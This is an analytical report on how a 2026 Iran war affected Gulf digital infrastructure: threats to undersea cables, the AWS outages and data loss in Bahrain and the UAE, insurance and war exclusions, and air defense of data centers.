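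Five months is a realistic figure. In 2024 a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor through the Red Sea and broke three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more failed there in September 2025, probably by accident. Three were out for five months, and the fourth was still out in March 2026. The National (2026) reported that internet service slowed in parts of the Middle East, India and Pakistan.

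In May the maritime data company Windward said ASN had paused all its repairs in the region after Iran announced it would charge fees for internet cables. ASN had not confirmed this when The National reported it. Since e-Marine is responsible for repairs in the Gulf, a pause by ASN might have changed little there. Windward also called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia, but Mauldin said the cables between them run through the Red Sea and come no closer than about 900 miles (1,450 km) to Hormuz.

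### Threats to the cables

No break in a Gulf cable had been confirmed as war damage by early November. Cloudflare, a network company that tracks internet traffic worldwide, recorded the AWS strikes as a major disruption in its first-quarter review. The cable damage it highlighted was in the Republic of Congo that quarter and in Saint Lucia in the second, according to its *Natural disasters and government interference*. These reviews do not list every fault, so they cannot rule out a small one in the Gulf. The pause could not slow existing traffic, because the unfinished part of Pearls carried none.

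In May, media linked to the IRGC proposed charging license fees for internet cables in the Strait of Hormuz, making technology companies follow Iranian law, and giving Iranian firms the sole right to repair the cables. US sanctions forbid American companies from paying such fees. The IRGC then threatened a "permit system", according to Middle East Monitor's *Iran Threatens Permit System for Internet Cables Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS University of London, told CNN that a state can set conditions for new cables in its own territorial sea but must honor existing contracts. Under that rule, Iran would have no authority over cables on the Omani side of the strait.

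The threats became more direct in October. An IRGC official said Iran could target seven cables under the strait if its own infrastructure came under attack. Two senior security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans, and one said it would also try to prevent repairs. Repair ships were already scarce, so blocking them might do more damage than the initial cuts.

That month, four ships linked to Iran lingered over cable routes in the Gulf of Oman, according to Windward's data. One tanker, the Celestial Sea, circled above the 2Africa cable for just over four hours on 14 October and switched off its tracking system the next day. Windward thought the ships might be mapping the cables or placing explosives. Their movements do not prove either, but they matter for the UAE because most of its cables land on the Gulf of Oman.

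### Routes over land

Before the war, Gulf companies had begun planning routes that avoid the sea passages. The table draws on Hancock, with dates calculated from the companies' announced schedules.

| Project | Path | Announced size | Planned timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre in Gulf | Undersea from Oman to Iraq, then over land through Turkey | Almost 2,000 km of sea cable; 720 terabits per second; over $500 million | Late 2027 | Needs cable ships inside Hormuz |
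| SONIC | Oman to Jeddah by way of Riyadh | 1,931 km | About February 2027 | Ends on the Red Sea |
| SilkLink | Saudi project across Syria to the Mediterranean | 4,500 km; $800 million | First phase from August 2027 to February 2028 | Instability in Syria |
| WorldLink | Undersea from the UAE to Iraq, then over land to Turkey | $700 million | In phases to about 2031 | Needs work in the Gulf and in Iraq |

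SONIC looks like the most useful of these in the near term, because it needs no ships and crosses only Oman and Saudi Arabia. It avoids both Hormuz and the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Traffic for Europe would still need a route onward from Jeddah, and two of the cables that failed in September 2025 broke near there, according to Fortune (2025).

Fibre in Gulf has the largest announced capacity, but the closure that stopped Pearls also hinders it. Ooredoo has kept working on the land sections and on surveys elsewhere, while the Iraqi section is delayed. WorldLink has a similar problem. SilkLink would avoid the Gulf, but it revives a route that the Syrian civil war cut.

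Land cables can hold up to 144 fiber pairs, compared with 16 to 24 in a typical new sea cable, Steptoe notes. Repair crews can reach them by road, but land cables cost more to build, and one government or armed group along the way can block the whole route. Signal delay is a minor concern, since light would need about 10 milliseconds to travel the length of SONIC and 22 to cover 4,500 km.

Satellites could not replace the cables. One fiber pair on 2Africa's West African section carries 21 terabits per second, which Steptoe equates to about a million satellite connections. Meta's next large cable, Project Waterworth, will not help the Gulf either, because it will link the United States, India, South Africa and Brazil while bypassing the Middle East.

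### What the pause means for AI exports

Steptoe argues that the Gulf's ability to export AI compute reliably is "completely dependent" on its undersea cables. How much cable capacity an AI site needs depends on what it does. If ten million people abroad used a chatbot at once, each receiving 10 kilobits of text per second, they would need 100 gigabits per second in total, about half a percent of the capacity of one 2Africa fiber pair. If they all watched AI-generated video at 5 megabits per second instead, they would need 50 terabits per second, more than two pairs can carry.

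Training needs little network capacity once the data has arrived. Transferring a 10-petabyte training set at 100 gigabits per second would take about nine days, which is slow but tolerable for a job that lasts months. The Abu Dhabi AI campus could therefore train models or answer text questions without Pearls, using the UAE's existing cables and land links.

The pause mainly hurts reliability. A bank in Europe that depends on an AI service in Abu Dhabi will want several routes that are unlikely to fail together. Pearls would have added capacity and another landing in Abu Dhabi, but its Gulf section would have run through the Strait of Hormuz with the older cables. One anchor or one closure could affect them all, much as one enemy could reach several AWS zones. SONIC would protect the campus's connections against war better than another cable through the strait.

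The delay could hurt Bahrain and Qatar more, because all their sea cables pass through the strait. Sites there that serve local customers are less exposed. Ooredoo's chief executive expects strong demand from customers whose data cannot leave the country, and their traffic can stay on domestic lines. But those customers would need international lines to copy their data abroad in an emergency, and a cable failure during an attack could slow or stop the transfer.

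## From repair to permanent data loss, April to December 2026

Some AWS customers had not copied their data out of Bahrain or the UAE before they lost access to it. They could get it back only if AWS repaired the damaged sites or recovered the data from them. The table shows how AWS's public estimates of the recovery time changed.

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | No outage reported yet |
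| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | No estimate; an update "in the coming months" | No estimate; an update in early 2027 |

### The notices of 30 April

On 30 April AWS posted two short notices within 20 minutes of each other, its first on the status log in eight weeks. It called the Bahrain region "unavailable" and told customers to recover from backups elsewhere. Some workloads still ran normally in the UAE region, but AWS wrote that the region could not "reliably support customer applications" and urged customers to move out everything they could still reach. AWS suspended "relevant billing operations" in both regions until normal service returned, without specifying which charges it meant.

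AWS posted the Bahrain notice late. It gives each notice a severity code, from 0 for a resolved problem to 3 for the most serious. It coded all its March notices on Bahrain as 1 and posted no more about the region on its public log until 30 April, when it raised the code to 3. By then MongoDB had been telling its customers for four weeks that their Bahrain databases did not work. AWS may have warned affected customers through their private dashboards, but anyone relying on the public log in April would have seen a fairly minor fault in one zone.

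AWS also did not warn on 30 April that it might never recover some of the data. It wrote about restoring "normal operations", so a customer without a backup could reasonably have decided to wait. MongoDB had been more direct about Bahrain since 1 April, and it let customers postpone the expiry of their UAE backups. Backup systems usually delete old copies on a schedule, so during a long outage they can delete the last good copy of a database that is no longer running.

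### What AWS could not restore

On 15 September AWS announced that it had finished assessing the damage and could not restore everything.

| Where a customer's only copy was | AWS's position on 15 September |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the Bahrain region | Cannot restore it |
| UAE zone 2 | Cannot restore it |
| UAE zone 1 or 3 | Still working on it |
| A UAE regional service, such as S3 or DynamoDB | Still working on it |

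AWS limited both losses to data and resources "hosted exclusively" in the places it named. A company that ran a virtual server in UAE zone 2 has lost the data on the server's disk if it never took a snapshot. If it did, the snapshot is probably among the regional resources that AWS is still trying to recover, because AWS keeps snapshots in S3. If the company had a second copy of its database in zone 3, recovering that copy depends on whether AWS can repair the zone. If it had a copy in Germany, it lost at most the changes made since that copy was last updated.

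In Bahrain, customers can recover their data only from a copy outside the region. A customer that followed AWS's standard advice and spread its application over all three zones could still have lost everything.

S3 normally spreads files over at least three zones, but AWS's *Amazon S3 Storage Classes* describes one type of storage, One Zone-Infrequent Access, that keeps them in a single zone. It costs 20% less than the equivalent three-zone storage, and AWS recommends it for backups and for data that customers can recreate. Files of this type in UAE zone 2 are presumably lost, although AWS is still trying to recover S3 data across the region.

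Besides data, "resources" includes servers, network settings and access rules, which a customer has to rebuild even if every file is safe abroad.

Some news coverage, such as the AFP report *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026), did not clearly distinguish between recovering old data and reopening the sites. AWS had written that it could not restore certain data, and it was already replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. A rebuilt zone 2 could open with new servers that held none of the old data.

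AWS has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost. It wrote that most Bahrain customers had moved before the region became unavailable in April, and that it had helped the rest restart elsewhere, from backups "where available" or with unspecified "alternative solutions". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) applies the phrase "alternative solutions" to most customers in both regions. In its notice, AWS used the phrase only for customers who were still in the Bahrain region when it failed, who were the most likely to have lost data.

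In its Bahrain notices, AWS first urged customers to migrate on 3 March, about three weeks before the second zone had trouble and at least four weeks before it failed. That was enough time for many moves, but perhaps not for a customer that first needed a regulator's permission or had to copy a very large archive.

It is also unclear when the Bahrain data became unrecoverable. The region went down in April, but Iranian strikes reportedly damaged two data centers there in July, including one that held AWS equipment. AWS did not mention the July strikes in its September notice. The strikes may have destroyed disks that AWS could otherwise have read, or the data may already have been unrecoverable.

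### The unexplained trouble in UAE zone 1

On 3 March AWS wrote that UAE zone 1 "continues to operate normally", apart from some services that depended on the other two zones. In September it listed zones 1 and 3 among the "other affected Availability Zones" and said it was working to recover resources in both, but did not explain the change.

AWS wrote that it was recovering zonal resources, such as servers and disks, in zone 1, which suggests a problem inside the zone in addition to the failures around it. But AWS might have called zone 1 "affected" only because its servers depended on regional services such as S3.

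If something did go wrong in the third UAE zone, it probably happened after early April. The internal Amazon memo quoted on 3 April described one UAE zone as down and another as impaired, which leaves one working. On 8 April MongoDB still counted two impaired zones. Its next update, on 6 May, described the whole region as impaired, but it cited AWS's notice of 30 April, so the new wording may not reflect a new fault.

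A third strike on an AWS site in the UAE could explain the change, but neither AWS nor the UAE government has reported one. Alternatively, AWS might have shut down part of zone 1 for safety or moved equipment out of it. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

### What "eleven nines" means

Cloud companies measure the safety of stored data by availability, the share of time that customers can reach a file, and durability, the chance that the file still exists after a year. In March, customers in the UAE knew that S3 had an availability problem but couldn't tell whether their files still existed. Customers in Bahrain learned from the September notice whether theirs did.

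AWS designs standard S3 storage for 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and 99.999999999% durability, according to its *Data protection in Amazon S3*. The durability figure, which engineers call "eleven nines", means that each file has a 1-in-100-billion chance of being lost in a given year. In an Amazon example quoted by Quinn (2021) in *S3’s Durability Guarantees Aren’t What You Think*, a customer with 10 million files should expect to lose one every 10,000 years.

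AWS does not publish the calculation behind its figure, but Backblaze, a smaller storage company, published one for its own service in 2018 and also arrived at eleven nines. It works as follows:

1. Backblaze turns each file into 20 overlapping pieces on 20 different drives. Any 17 pieces are enough to rebuild the file, so it takes four lost drives to destroy it.
2. Each drive has a 0.41% chance of failing beyond recovery in a year. When one fails, Backblaze needs an average of 6.5 days to recreate its contents from the others.
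3. In any 6.5-day period, the expected number of failures among the 20 drives is therefore 0.0041 × 20 ÷ 56, or about 0.0015.
4. If drives fail independently, the chance of four failures in the same period is about 0.0015⁴ ÷ 24, or roughly 2 in 10 trillion.
5. A year has 56 such periods, which brings the yearly chance of loss to about 1 in 100 billion.

Nearly all of this calculated safety comes from step 4, which raises a small number to the fourth power. That step is valid only if the drives fail independently, so the calculation doesn't apply to a fire that destroys four of them together.

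Backblaze acknowledged that beyond about eight nines, durability figures become "purely academic" because other causes of data loss are far more likely. The first it listed was an armed conflict that "takes out data center(s)".

AWS's figure seems to leave out disasters too. AWS also quotes eleven nines for its one-zone storage, while warning that customers may lose this data if the zone is damaged. Quinn concluded that the calculation excludes disasters. The matching figures alone don't prove this, because AWS designs S3 to "exceed" eleven nines, so three-zone storage might be much safer than the figure while one-zone storage only just reaches it. But the chance that a fire, flood or earthquake destroys a zone is surely higher than 1 in 100 billion a year, so the one-zone figure cannot include it.

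Including even a remote chance of war greatly lowers the calculated durability. Suppose a region has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys all the data in it. Its annual durability is then at most 99.99%, or four nines, no matter how reliable its drives are or how many copies it keeps. A customer with 10 million files would lose an average of 1,000 a year to such attacks, but they would all be lost at once rather than a few at a time. A full copy in a distant region with the same risk would cut the annual chance of losing everything to 1 in 100 million, as long as one war could not reach both.

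S3 can also lose a file without losing every piece of it. AWS does not publish how it divides files among zones, but Quinn presumes that it uses a method like Backblaze's. For example, if S3 split each file into nine pieces, stored three in each zone and needed any six to rebuild it, the file would survive the loss of one zone. Losing two zones would leave only three pieces, too few to rebuild the file even if the last zone were undamaged. This may be why AWS could not rescue S3 data from Bahrain.

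In the same example, with zone 2 in the UAE gone, S3 would need all six pieces in zones 1 and 3 to rebuild a file. If 1% of the disks in those two zones were unreadable, about 6% of files (1 − 0.99⁶) would be missing at least one piece and could not be rebuilt. So even though AWS is still working on regional data, customers may not get all of it back.

AWS's acknowledgement that the Bahrain damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand was consistent with its technical documents, which promise only that those services can survive the loss of one zone. AWS words its advertising less carefully. *Amazon S3 Storage Classes* credits three-zone storage with "built-in resilience against widespread disaster", although it also recommends using several regions for customers who need geographic resilience. In 2021 Quinn advised customers to keep a backup elsewhere, such as another region,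 a separate AWS account or another cloud company. He was more worried about employees accidentally deleting files than about war, but a backup in a distant region can protect against both.

### Why the repairs took so long

AWS has not published a full account of the repairs. In its March notices, it cited staff safety and the need to work with local authorities, as well as the physical damage. Amazon mentioned the first two again in an undated statement on Bahrain. AWS also planned to check the stored data, and repair it if necessary, when it restored the two UAE zones.

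The months of delay must have come mainly from restoring power, cooling and working servers, or from disks too badly damaged to read. Checking the data would not take months by itself. A 20-terabyte disk that reads 200 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours to read in full, and technicians can read thousands of disks at once if they have power, cooling and working servers.

Continuing attacks certainly slowed the work in Bahrain. Drones disrupted the region again in late March, and more strikes followed in April and July. Repair crews could not safely work in a building that Iran might hit again, and AWS had little reason to install expensive servers there. But fighting eased for about three months after the ceasefire of 8 April, and AWS did not reopen either region in that time, so danger was probably not the only obstacle.

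A lack of money is an unlikely explanation. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned $220 billion in capital spending for 2026. The $5 billion AWS had planned to spend in the UAE through 2036 is about 2% of that. Equipment may have been harder to find. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that computing capacity was scarce worldwide. Amazon could earn money sooner by installing new servers in a safe place with waiting customers than in a region it had told everyone to leave. However, AWS has not cited an equipment shortage or said that it gave other regions priority.

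### The state of the two regions in December

AWS says it is replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and intends to restore service there. For Bahrain, it promised only to support customers "in the long term" and to give an update in early 2027. It did not mention rebuilding there but has not ruled it out. Haranas quotes the UAE plan directly after a sentence about both countries, which could lead readers to think AWS is also replacing its Bahrain sites.

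On 13 November AWS still gave its most serious code to both regions and to 135 of the 140 services on its UAE list. It had cleared the other five on 15 September, minutes after posting its notices. This was not a sign of recovery in the Gulf, because the five were worldwide services such as the management console, which had been working again since March. By contrast, when a networking fault hit mainly one zone in Tokyo on 11 November, AWS fixed it in under six hours.

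MongoDB marked its Gulf incident as "resolved" on 3 September, but said in the same post that the outage was continuing and that it was only tidying its status page. By early December AWS had neither posted the further UAE update it had promised nor announced a reopening date for either region.

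## Who pays: insurance, contracts and the cost of war risk

Amazon must pay to replace its damaged equipment in the Gulf unless an insurer does. Its customers will probably bear most of their own losses, such as missed sales and data they can't get back.

### Amazon's losses

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to investors for January to March, includes charges for "damaged data centers in the Middle East" under "other operating expense". That expense totaled $447 million, but it also includes write-downs of other assets, and Amazon did not give a separate figure for the data centers. The total was $308 million a year earlier, before the war, so the data centers account for about $139 million if the other items were the same in both years. The total is a net figure, so other income may have partly offset the charges.

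These are small amounts for Amazon. AWS alone had an operating income of $14.2 billion that quarter and $16.6 billion the next, according to Amazon (2026).

Rebuilding could cost much more than the charge. Companies normally write off the book value of damaged equipment, which falls as the equipment ages. A $10,000 server with an expected life of five years has a book value of $4,000 after three, but replacing it may cost $10,000 or more. The quarter also ended the day before the reported 1 April strike in Bahrain, so the charge may leave out much of the damage there.

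Amazon lost income too. AWS waived all usage charges in the UAE region for March, according to CSO (2026). It removed the usage from billing reports so customers would not see a charge, but told CSO it had kept the data and would provide it on request. Customers might need those records to show an insurer what they were running when the drones hit.

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put the waived charges at about $150 million, or about 1.2% of AWS's average monthly sales that quarter. The $150 million is a press estimate, not an Amazon figure. Multiplying it by the number of months since March would overstate Amazon's loss, because many customers moved to other AWS regions and pay for their computing there.

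It is unclear whether Amazon had insurance against war in the Gulf. The company warned in its quarterly report that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for losses from events that include armed hostilities. The same warning covers computer viruses and energy shortages, so little can be inferred from it about the Gulf sites. Amazon also lists "self-insurance liabilities" among its accounting estimates, which means it carries some risks itself instead of paying an insurer. It could easily afford to do so, with $143 billion in cash and securities at the end of March.

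### Which policies cover a drone strike

Standard property policies cover fires but typically exclude damage caused by war, and owners who want that protection buy it back separately, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability*. Insurers can pay for a few unrelated fires a year out of everyone's premiums, but they exclude war because it can damage hundreds of properties at once. Three availability zones were not enough for AWS for much the same reason, since a war can damage more than one zone at a time.

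The table shows how common types of insurance policy would usually treat an Iranian drone strike on a data center. Wording varies, so the outcome of a claim would depend on the contract.

| Policy | What it is for | Would it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Fire, storms and other accidental damage | No, because of the war exclusion |
| Business interruption | Income lost while insured damage is under repair | No, if the policy excludes the damage itself |
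| Terrorism | Politically motivated attacks by groups or individuals | Doubtful, because a state's armed forces attacked |
| Political violence, including war | Riots, rebellions, terrorism and war | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
| Cyber | Hacking, data theft and some computer failures | Probably not |

S&P Global also expected property damage claims to fall under political-violence policies and "war-on-land" policies, which cover war damage to buildings and other fixed property. It cited a forecast by the rating agency Moody's that Bapco Energy, whose refineries had been attacked, would make one of the first large claims.

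Insurers and owners often disagree about what counts as war. After Palestinian hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner in 1970, a US appeals court ruled that the attack was not an act of war because the hijackers were not acting for a government, so the airline's ordinary insurers had to pay. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the drugmaker Merck could claim on its property insurance for damage from NotPetya, a cyberattack that Washington blamed on Russia's military, because the war exclusion applied only to military action.

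Neither ruling would help the owner of a data center that Iran bombed. Iran was openly fighting a war, and the IRGC, part of its armed forces, claimed the attacks. War exclusions usually apply whether or not anyone has declared war. Terrorism policies usually exclude war too, so an owner with only terrorism insurance would probably not be covered, even though the United States lists the IRGC as a terrorist organization.

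Owners have more room to argue about damage that a drone did not directly cause. Water from firefighting damaged some AWS equipment. A policy that excludes losses that war causes "directly or indirectly" probably excludes such damage if a drone started the fire. Equipment that fails months later, after standing without cooling, is a harder case because a property insurer might blame the war and a war insurer might blame poor maintenance. Hart Energy (2026) reported that the legal fight over who would pay for damaged energy sites in the Gulf had begun by 18 March.

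Cyber insurance may not pay customers who lost data. Some cyber policies cover a cloud provider's outage, but they often exclude outages that begin with physical damage or a loss of power. Many also exclude war. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude war and the most serious state-backed cyberattacks.

### War insurance before and after March

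By 10 March insurers and brokers had received hundreds of requests for political-violence and terrorism insurance, including from data centers, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers see surge of political violence cover requests* (2026). Many came from Western businesses in the Gulf, which insurers considered more likely targets.

The table gives prices and limits published on 2 April for property on land. The first and third rows come from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, reported in Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026). The second comes from S&P Global Ratings, quoted in Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026).

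| Measure | Before the war | About 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of $100 million of war and terrorism cover | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Yearly price of war cover for Gulf real estate | Well below 1% of property value | 6% to 8% of property value |
| Most cover available for one data-center property | $3 billion | About $100 million |

Aon's new price is 5% of the amount insured, while S&P's is a percentage of the whole property's value. An owner who buys $100 million of cover for a $3 billion data center at Aon's price pays less than 0.2% of the property's value, but damage equal to a thirtieth of that value would use up the cover.

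Both prices date from six days before the April ceasefire, and prices may have fallen since. In May, MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage to oil and gas facilities* (2026) forecast that premiums for oil and gas sites would stay higher for some time.

Press accounts often quote war insurance rates for ships, which are not comparable with rates for data centers. Cover for ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz rose from 0.125–0.2% of the ship's value to about 5%, according to Insurance Business' *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes*. Shipowners often buy this cover one voyage at a time. S&P Global quoted rates of up to 1% of a ship's value for seven days in the Gulf. At 1% a week, insuring a ship there for a full year would cost 52% of its value.

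Marine insurers can also raise prices faster, because they can cancel war cover on seven days' notice and then offer new terms, according to Insurance Business' *War‑risk repricing gathers pace as Gulf tensions disrupt global insurance markets*. Policies for buildings usually run for a year, so an owner who had bought war cover in January could keep the old price until renewal, while a neighbor without it had to pay the new price. Peiser estimated that global insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East at the old, lower prices.

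Insurers had little experience with losses on this scale. They had lost an estimated $750 million in four years of war in Ukraine, where they had sold far less cover. Peiser expected the Middle East losses to exceed that even if the fighting had stopped on 2 April.

### How insurers limit their losses

Insurers rarely insure a multibillion-dollar site alone. They cap what they will pay for one property, divide the risk among several companies and limit their total exposure in a country. They also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In the Gulf, local insurers write many of the political-violence policies and pass much of the risk to reinsurers in London, according to *War with Iran*, by the law firm Kennedys.

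Insurers and reinsurers may dispute whether several strikes count as one event. Suppose an insurer loses $60 million at each of three data centers, and its reinsurer covers losses above $100 million per event. The reinsurer pays $80 million of the $180 million total if the strikes count as one event, and nothing if they count as three. Some contracts treat all losses within a set period, often 72 hours, as one event. The two UAE zones failed about 17 hours apart, so an insurer with such a contract could probably combine those losses. It might not be able to add the Bahrain loss if the contract also limits an event to one country.

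### What AWS owes its customers

TeleGeography notes that customers are responsible for keeping their own remote backups. Under its standard customer agreement, AWS is not liable for failures caused by war or other events beyond its reasonable control. For other failures, the agreement generally limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

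AWS promises a minimum level of availability for many services. When it falls short, customers can claim service credits, which reduce their later bills. But AWS's terms exclude outages caused by events beyond its control, so it probably did not owe credits for the strikes. It most likely waived the March charges to keep customers.

Even full credits would cover little of a customer's loss. A company that pays AWS $20,000 a month and loses $500,000 in sales would recover 4% of its loss from a full month's credit. If it could prove that AWS was liable, it could recover at most 12 months of fees, or $240,000, which is less than half of its loss.

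A customer could argue that something other than the war caused its loss. On 1 March, for example, a control-plane fault kept some customers from switching to working servers in another UAE zone. Those customers could say that AWS should have designed the control plane to handle the loss of a zone. AWS would reply that the fault appeared only because a drone had disabled a zone. Even if the customers were right, AWS's liability limit could still apply.

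The customers of software companies that build on AWS may have better claims. Suppose a payroll company promised to keep a backup in Europe but kept it in Bahrain, where the war destroyed it. The company would have trouble using the war as an excuse, because the war did not stop it from making a backup in Europe earlier. If it had promised only daily backups, without saying where, its customers would have a weaker case.

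Some businesses have contingent business-interruption insurance, which covers income lost when a supplier's property is damaged. A shop could claim on it after an ordinary fire at its cloud provider, but another war exclusion would usually block a claim after a drone strike unless the shop had bought war cover that extended to its suppliers.

### The insurance bill for a $10 billion site

For an AI data center, a lack of available insurance could be a bigger problem than its price. As an illustration, suppose a site costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips that last five years, and the owner has borrowed $7 billion at 7% interest.

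| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing the chips | $1.2 billion |
| Interest | $490 million |
| Power, staff and maintenance | $250 million |
| War insurance at 0.1% of the site's value | $10 million |
| War insurance at 1% of the site's value | $100 million |

If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the owner pays $90 million more a year, which adds just under 5% to its costs. That would reduce profits but probably not stop the project. At S&P's wartime rate of 6% to 8%, the premium would be $600 million to $800 million, more than the interest on the debt.

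But in early April the owner could not have insured the whole site at any of these rates. Aon's limit was about $100 million for one property, which would have left 99% of the site's value without war cover. Lenders to large projects commonly require enough insurance to repay them if the site is destroyed. Repayment of $6.9 billion of this site's debt would have depended on the site surviving or the owner having other money.

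The lender could agree to lend only $4 billion, and the owner would have to raise another $3 billion from investors. If investors want a 12% return instead of the lender's 7%, the change costs $150 million a year, more than the increase in the insurance premium. The lender could also demand a guarantee from a wealthy parent company, or refuse to lend at all. MEED expected lenders to pay more attention to political violence when they assess energy projects in the Gulf, and they have the same reasons to do so for data centers.

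Amazon has less need to satisfy such lenders because, unlike a developer whose main asset is one Gulf campus, it can pay for a data center from its own cash or borrow against the whole company. Scarce insurance therefore favors very large companies and state-backed ones. Physical defenses might persuade insurers to offer more cover, but the owner would have to pay for them.

### State guarantees

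A government can insure risks that private insurers will not cover. After IRA bombings in London, Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, a pool of insurers backed by the Treasury, to cover terrorism. During the Iran war, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that supports investment abroad, announced a $20 billion insurance program for ships. The announcement came as several marine insurers were withdrawing war cover from the Gulf, according to *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market* (Bolivar, 2026).

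The DFC program covers eligible ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, not buildings. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) distinguishes it from the DFC's older political-risk insurance, which covers investments in emerging markets against political violence and government seizure. The older insurance is closer to what a data center would need, but a site in a country as rich as the UAE might not qualify, and a $10 billion project would be a very large risk for one policy.

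In the example of the $10 billion site, a state could guarantee the $6.9 billion of debt that private insurance did not cover. If the site had a 1% chance of total destruction each year, the guarantee would cost the state an average of $69 million a year. Such guarantees are politically attractive, and their cost is easy to underestimate, because the state would pay nothing in most years, though it could owe the full $6.9 billion if the site were destroyed.

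The UAE could afford such a guarantee and controls the air defenses that protect the site. But it would have to pay while war was damaging its ports, airports and oil income. An American guarantee would avoid this problem, but US taxpayers would be insuring buildings that Iran attacks partly because they are American.

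## Protecting data centers against drones and missiles

Before 2026, data-center owners guarded their buildings mainly against intruders, fire, power cuts and bad weather. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) describes vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, which owners installed partly because they feared car bombs and smuggled explosives. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

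Most of these measures keep attackers away from the building. Blast pressure falls quickly with distance, so strong walls and windows may survive a truck bomb if a barrier stops the truck 50 meters away. But a drone can fly over the barrier and explode on the building. Engineers designed the other safeguards for accidents. These safeguards include backup generators, which firefighters shut off at AWS's UAE site on 1 March.

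In 2021 an accidental fire at a large data center in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million websites offline. Many customers permanently lost data because their backups were in the same building, according to DW.

Companies rarely considered war when they chose sites for commercial cloud data centers, according to Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026). The largest sites are also hard to hide. UNIDIR compares their size to that of small cities and considers them extremely costly to secure against physical attack.

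### What the UAE's defenses faced

Drones and ballistic missiles require different defenses. A Shahed-type drone flies at about 180 km/h and typically carries around 50 kg of explosive. Guns, small interceptors and electronic jamming can stop it. A ballistic missile can carry ten times as much explosive and comes down at several times the speed of sound, minutes after launch. Only specialized missiles can intercept it. The UAE's air-defense systems include the American THAAD and Patriot and the South Korean M-SAM II, according to Binnie.

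The table gives the UAE Ministry of Defence's running totals since 28 February. They come from Janes, WAM's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026) and Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 2 UAVs launched from Iran on Sunday* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 433 | 19 | 1,977 |
| 8 April, the day of the ceasefire | 537 | 26 | 2,256 |
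| 10 May | 551 | 29 | 2,265 |

The ministry counted weapons it had "engaged", which may include some it did not destroy. On 1 March it claimed to have engaged and destroyed every missile and drone it detected. But it also said in the same statement that five of the missiles had fallen into the sea, according to Aletihad. Later totals do not separate successes from failures, so they cannot be used to calculate an interception rate.

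According to the more detailed figures, by 3 March the defenders had missed about 7% of the drones but let only one ballistic missile land on UAE territory. If they kept missing drones at that rate until the ceasefire, roughly 160 got through. Drones were therefore the more likely danger to a data center in the UAE. However, Iran claimed to have used cruise missiles against Amazon in Bahrain in July, and a site defended only against drones would be vulnerable to them.

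### Why stopping 95% is not enough

If 20 drones fly toward one site and the defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each, they have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of stopping all 20. At least one drone gets through the other 64% of the time. The table gives the odds for other interception rates.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | Average number that get through |
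|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 4 |
| 93% | 77% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 64% | 1 |
| 99% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 99.5% | 10% | 0.1 |

The 93% row is close to the UAE's early interception rate. Ukraine was shooting down around 80% of incoming drones and missiles in April and aimed to reach 95% in 2026, according to AFP's *Ukraine lets firms deploy air defences against Russian attacks* (2026). A drone that gets through may still miss or do little damage, so these figures are not the odds of losing the site.

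The calculation also treats each interception as independent, but the same radar, crews and stock of interceptors deal with all 20 drones. Suppose the defenders stop 99% of drones in nine attacks out of ten, but only 59% in the tenth, because a radar fails or they run out of interceptors. The average is still 95%. At least one drone now gets through in only 26% of attacks, but about eight get through in the bad attack. For a cloud region, eight hits in one day could be worse than one hit on each of eight days, because AWS would have no time for repairs between hits.

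### Air defense for a country and for a site

National air defense covers data centers along with everything else in the area, so their owners need no weapons of their own. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. In his view, protecting data centers depends on whether governments include them in the same defense plans. Including them would help but would not guarantee their safety. In March, an Iranian drone started a fire at the industrial complex that houses the UAE's largest refinery, and the owner shut the refinery down.

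The main limits on air defense are the cost and supply of interceptors. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while a Shahed-type drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the UAE had fired one Patriot at each of the 2,256 drones it engaged up to 8 April, the interceptors would have cost about $9 billion. RUSI suggests that Iran's strikes served partly to use up Gulf states' stocks of interceptors. A commander who is running low may have to choose between protecting a data center and protecting an air base or a water plant.

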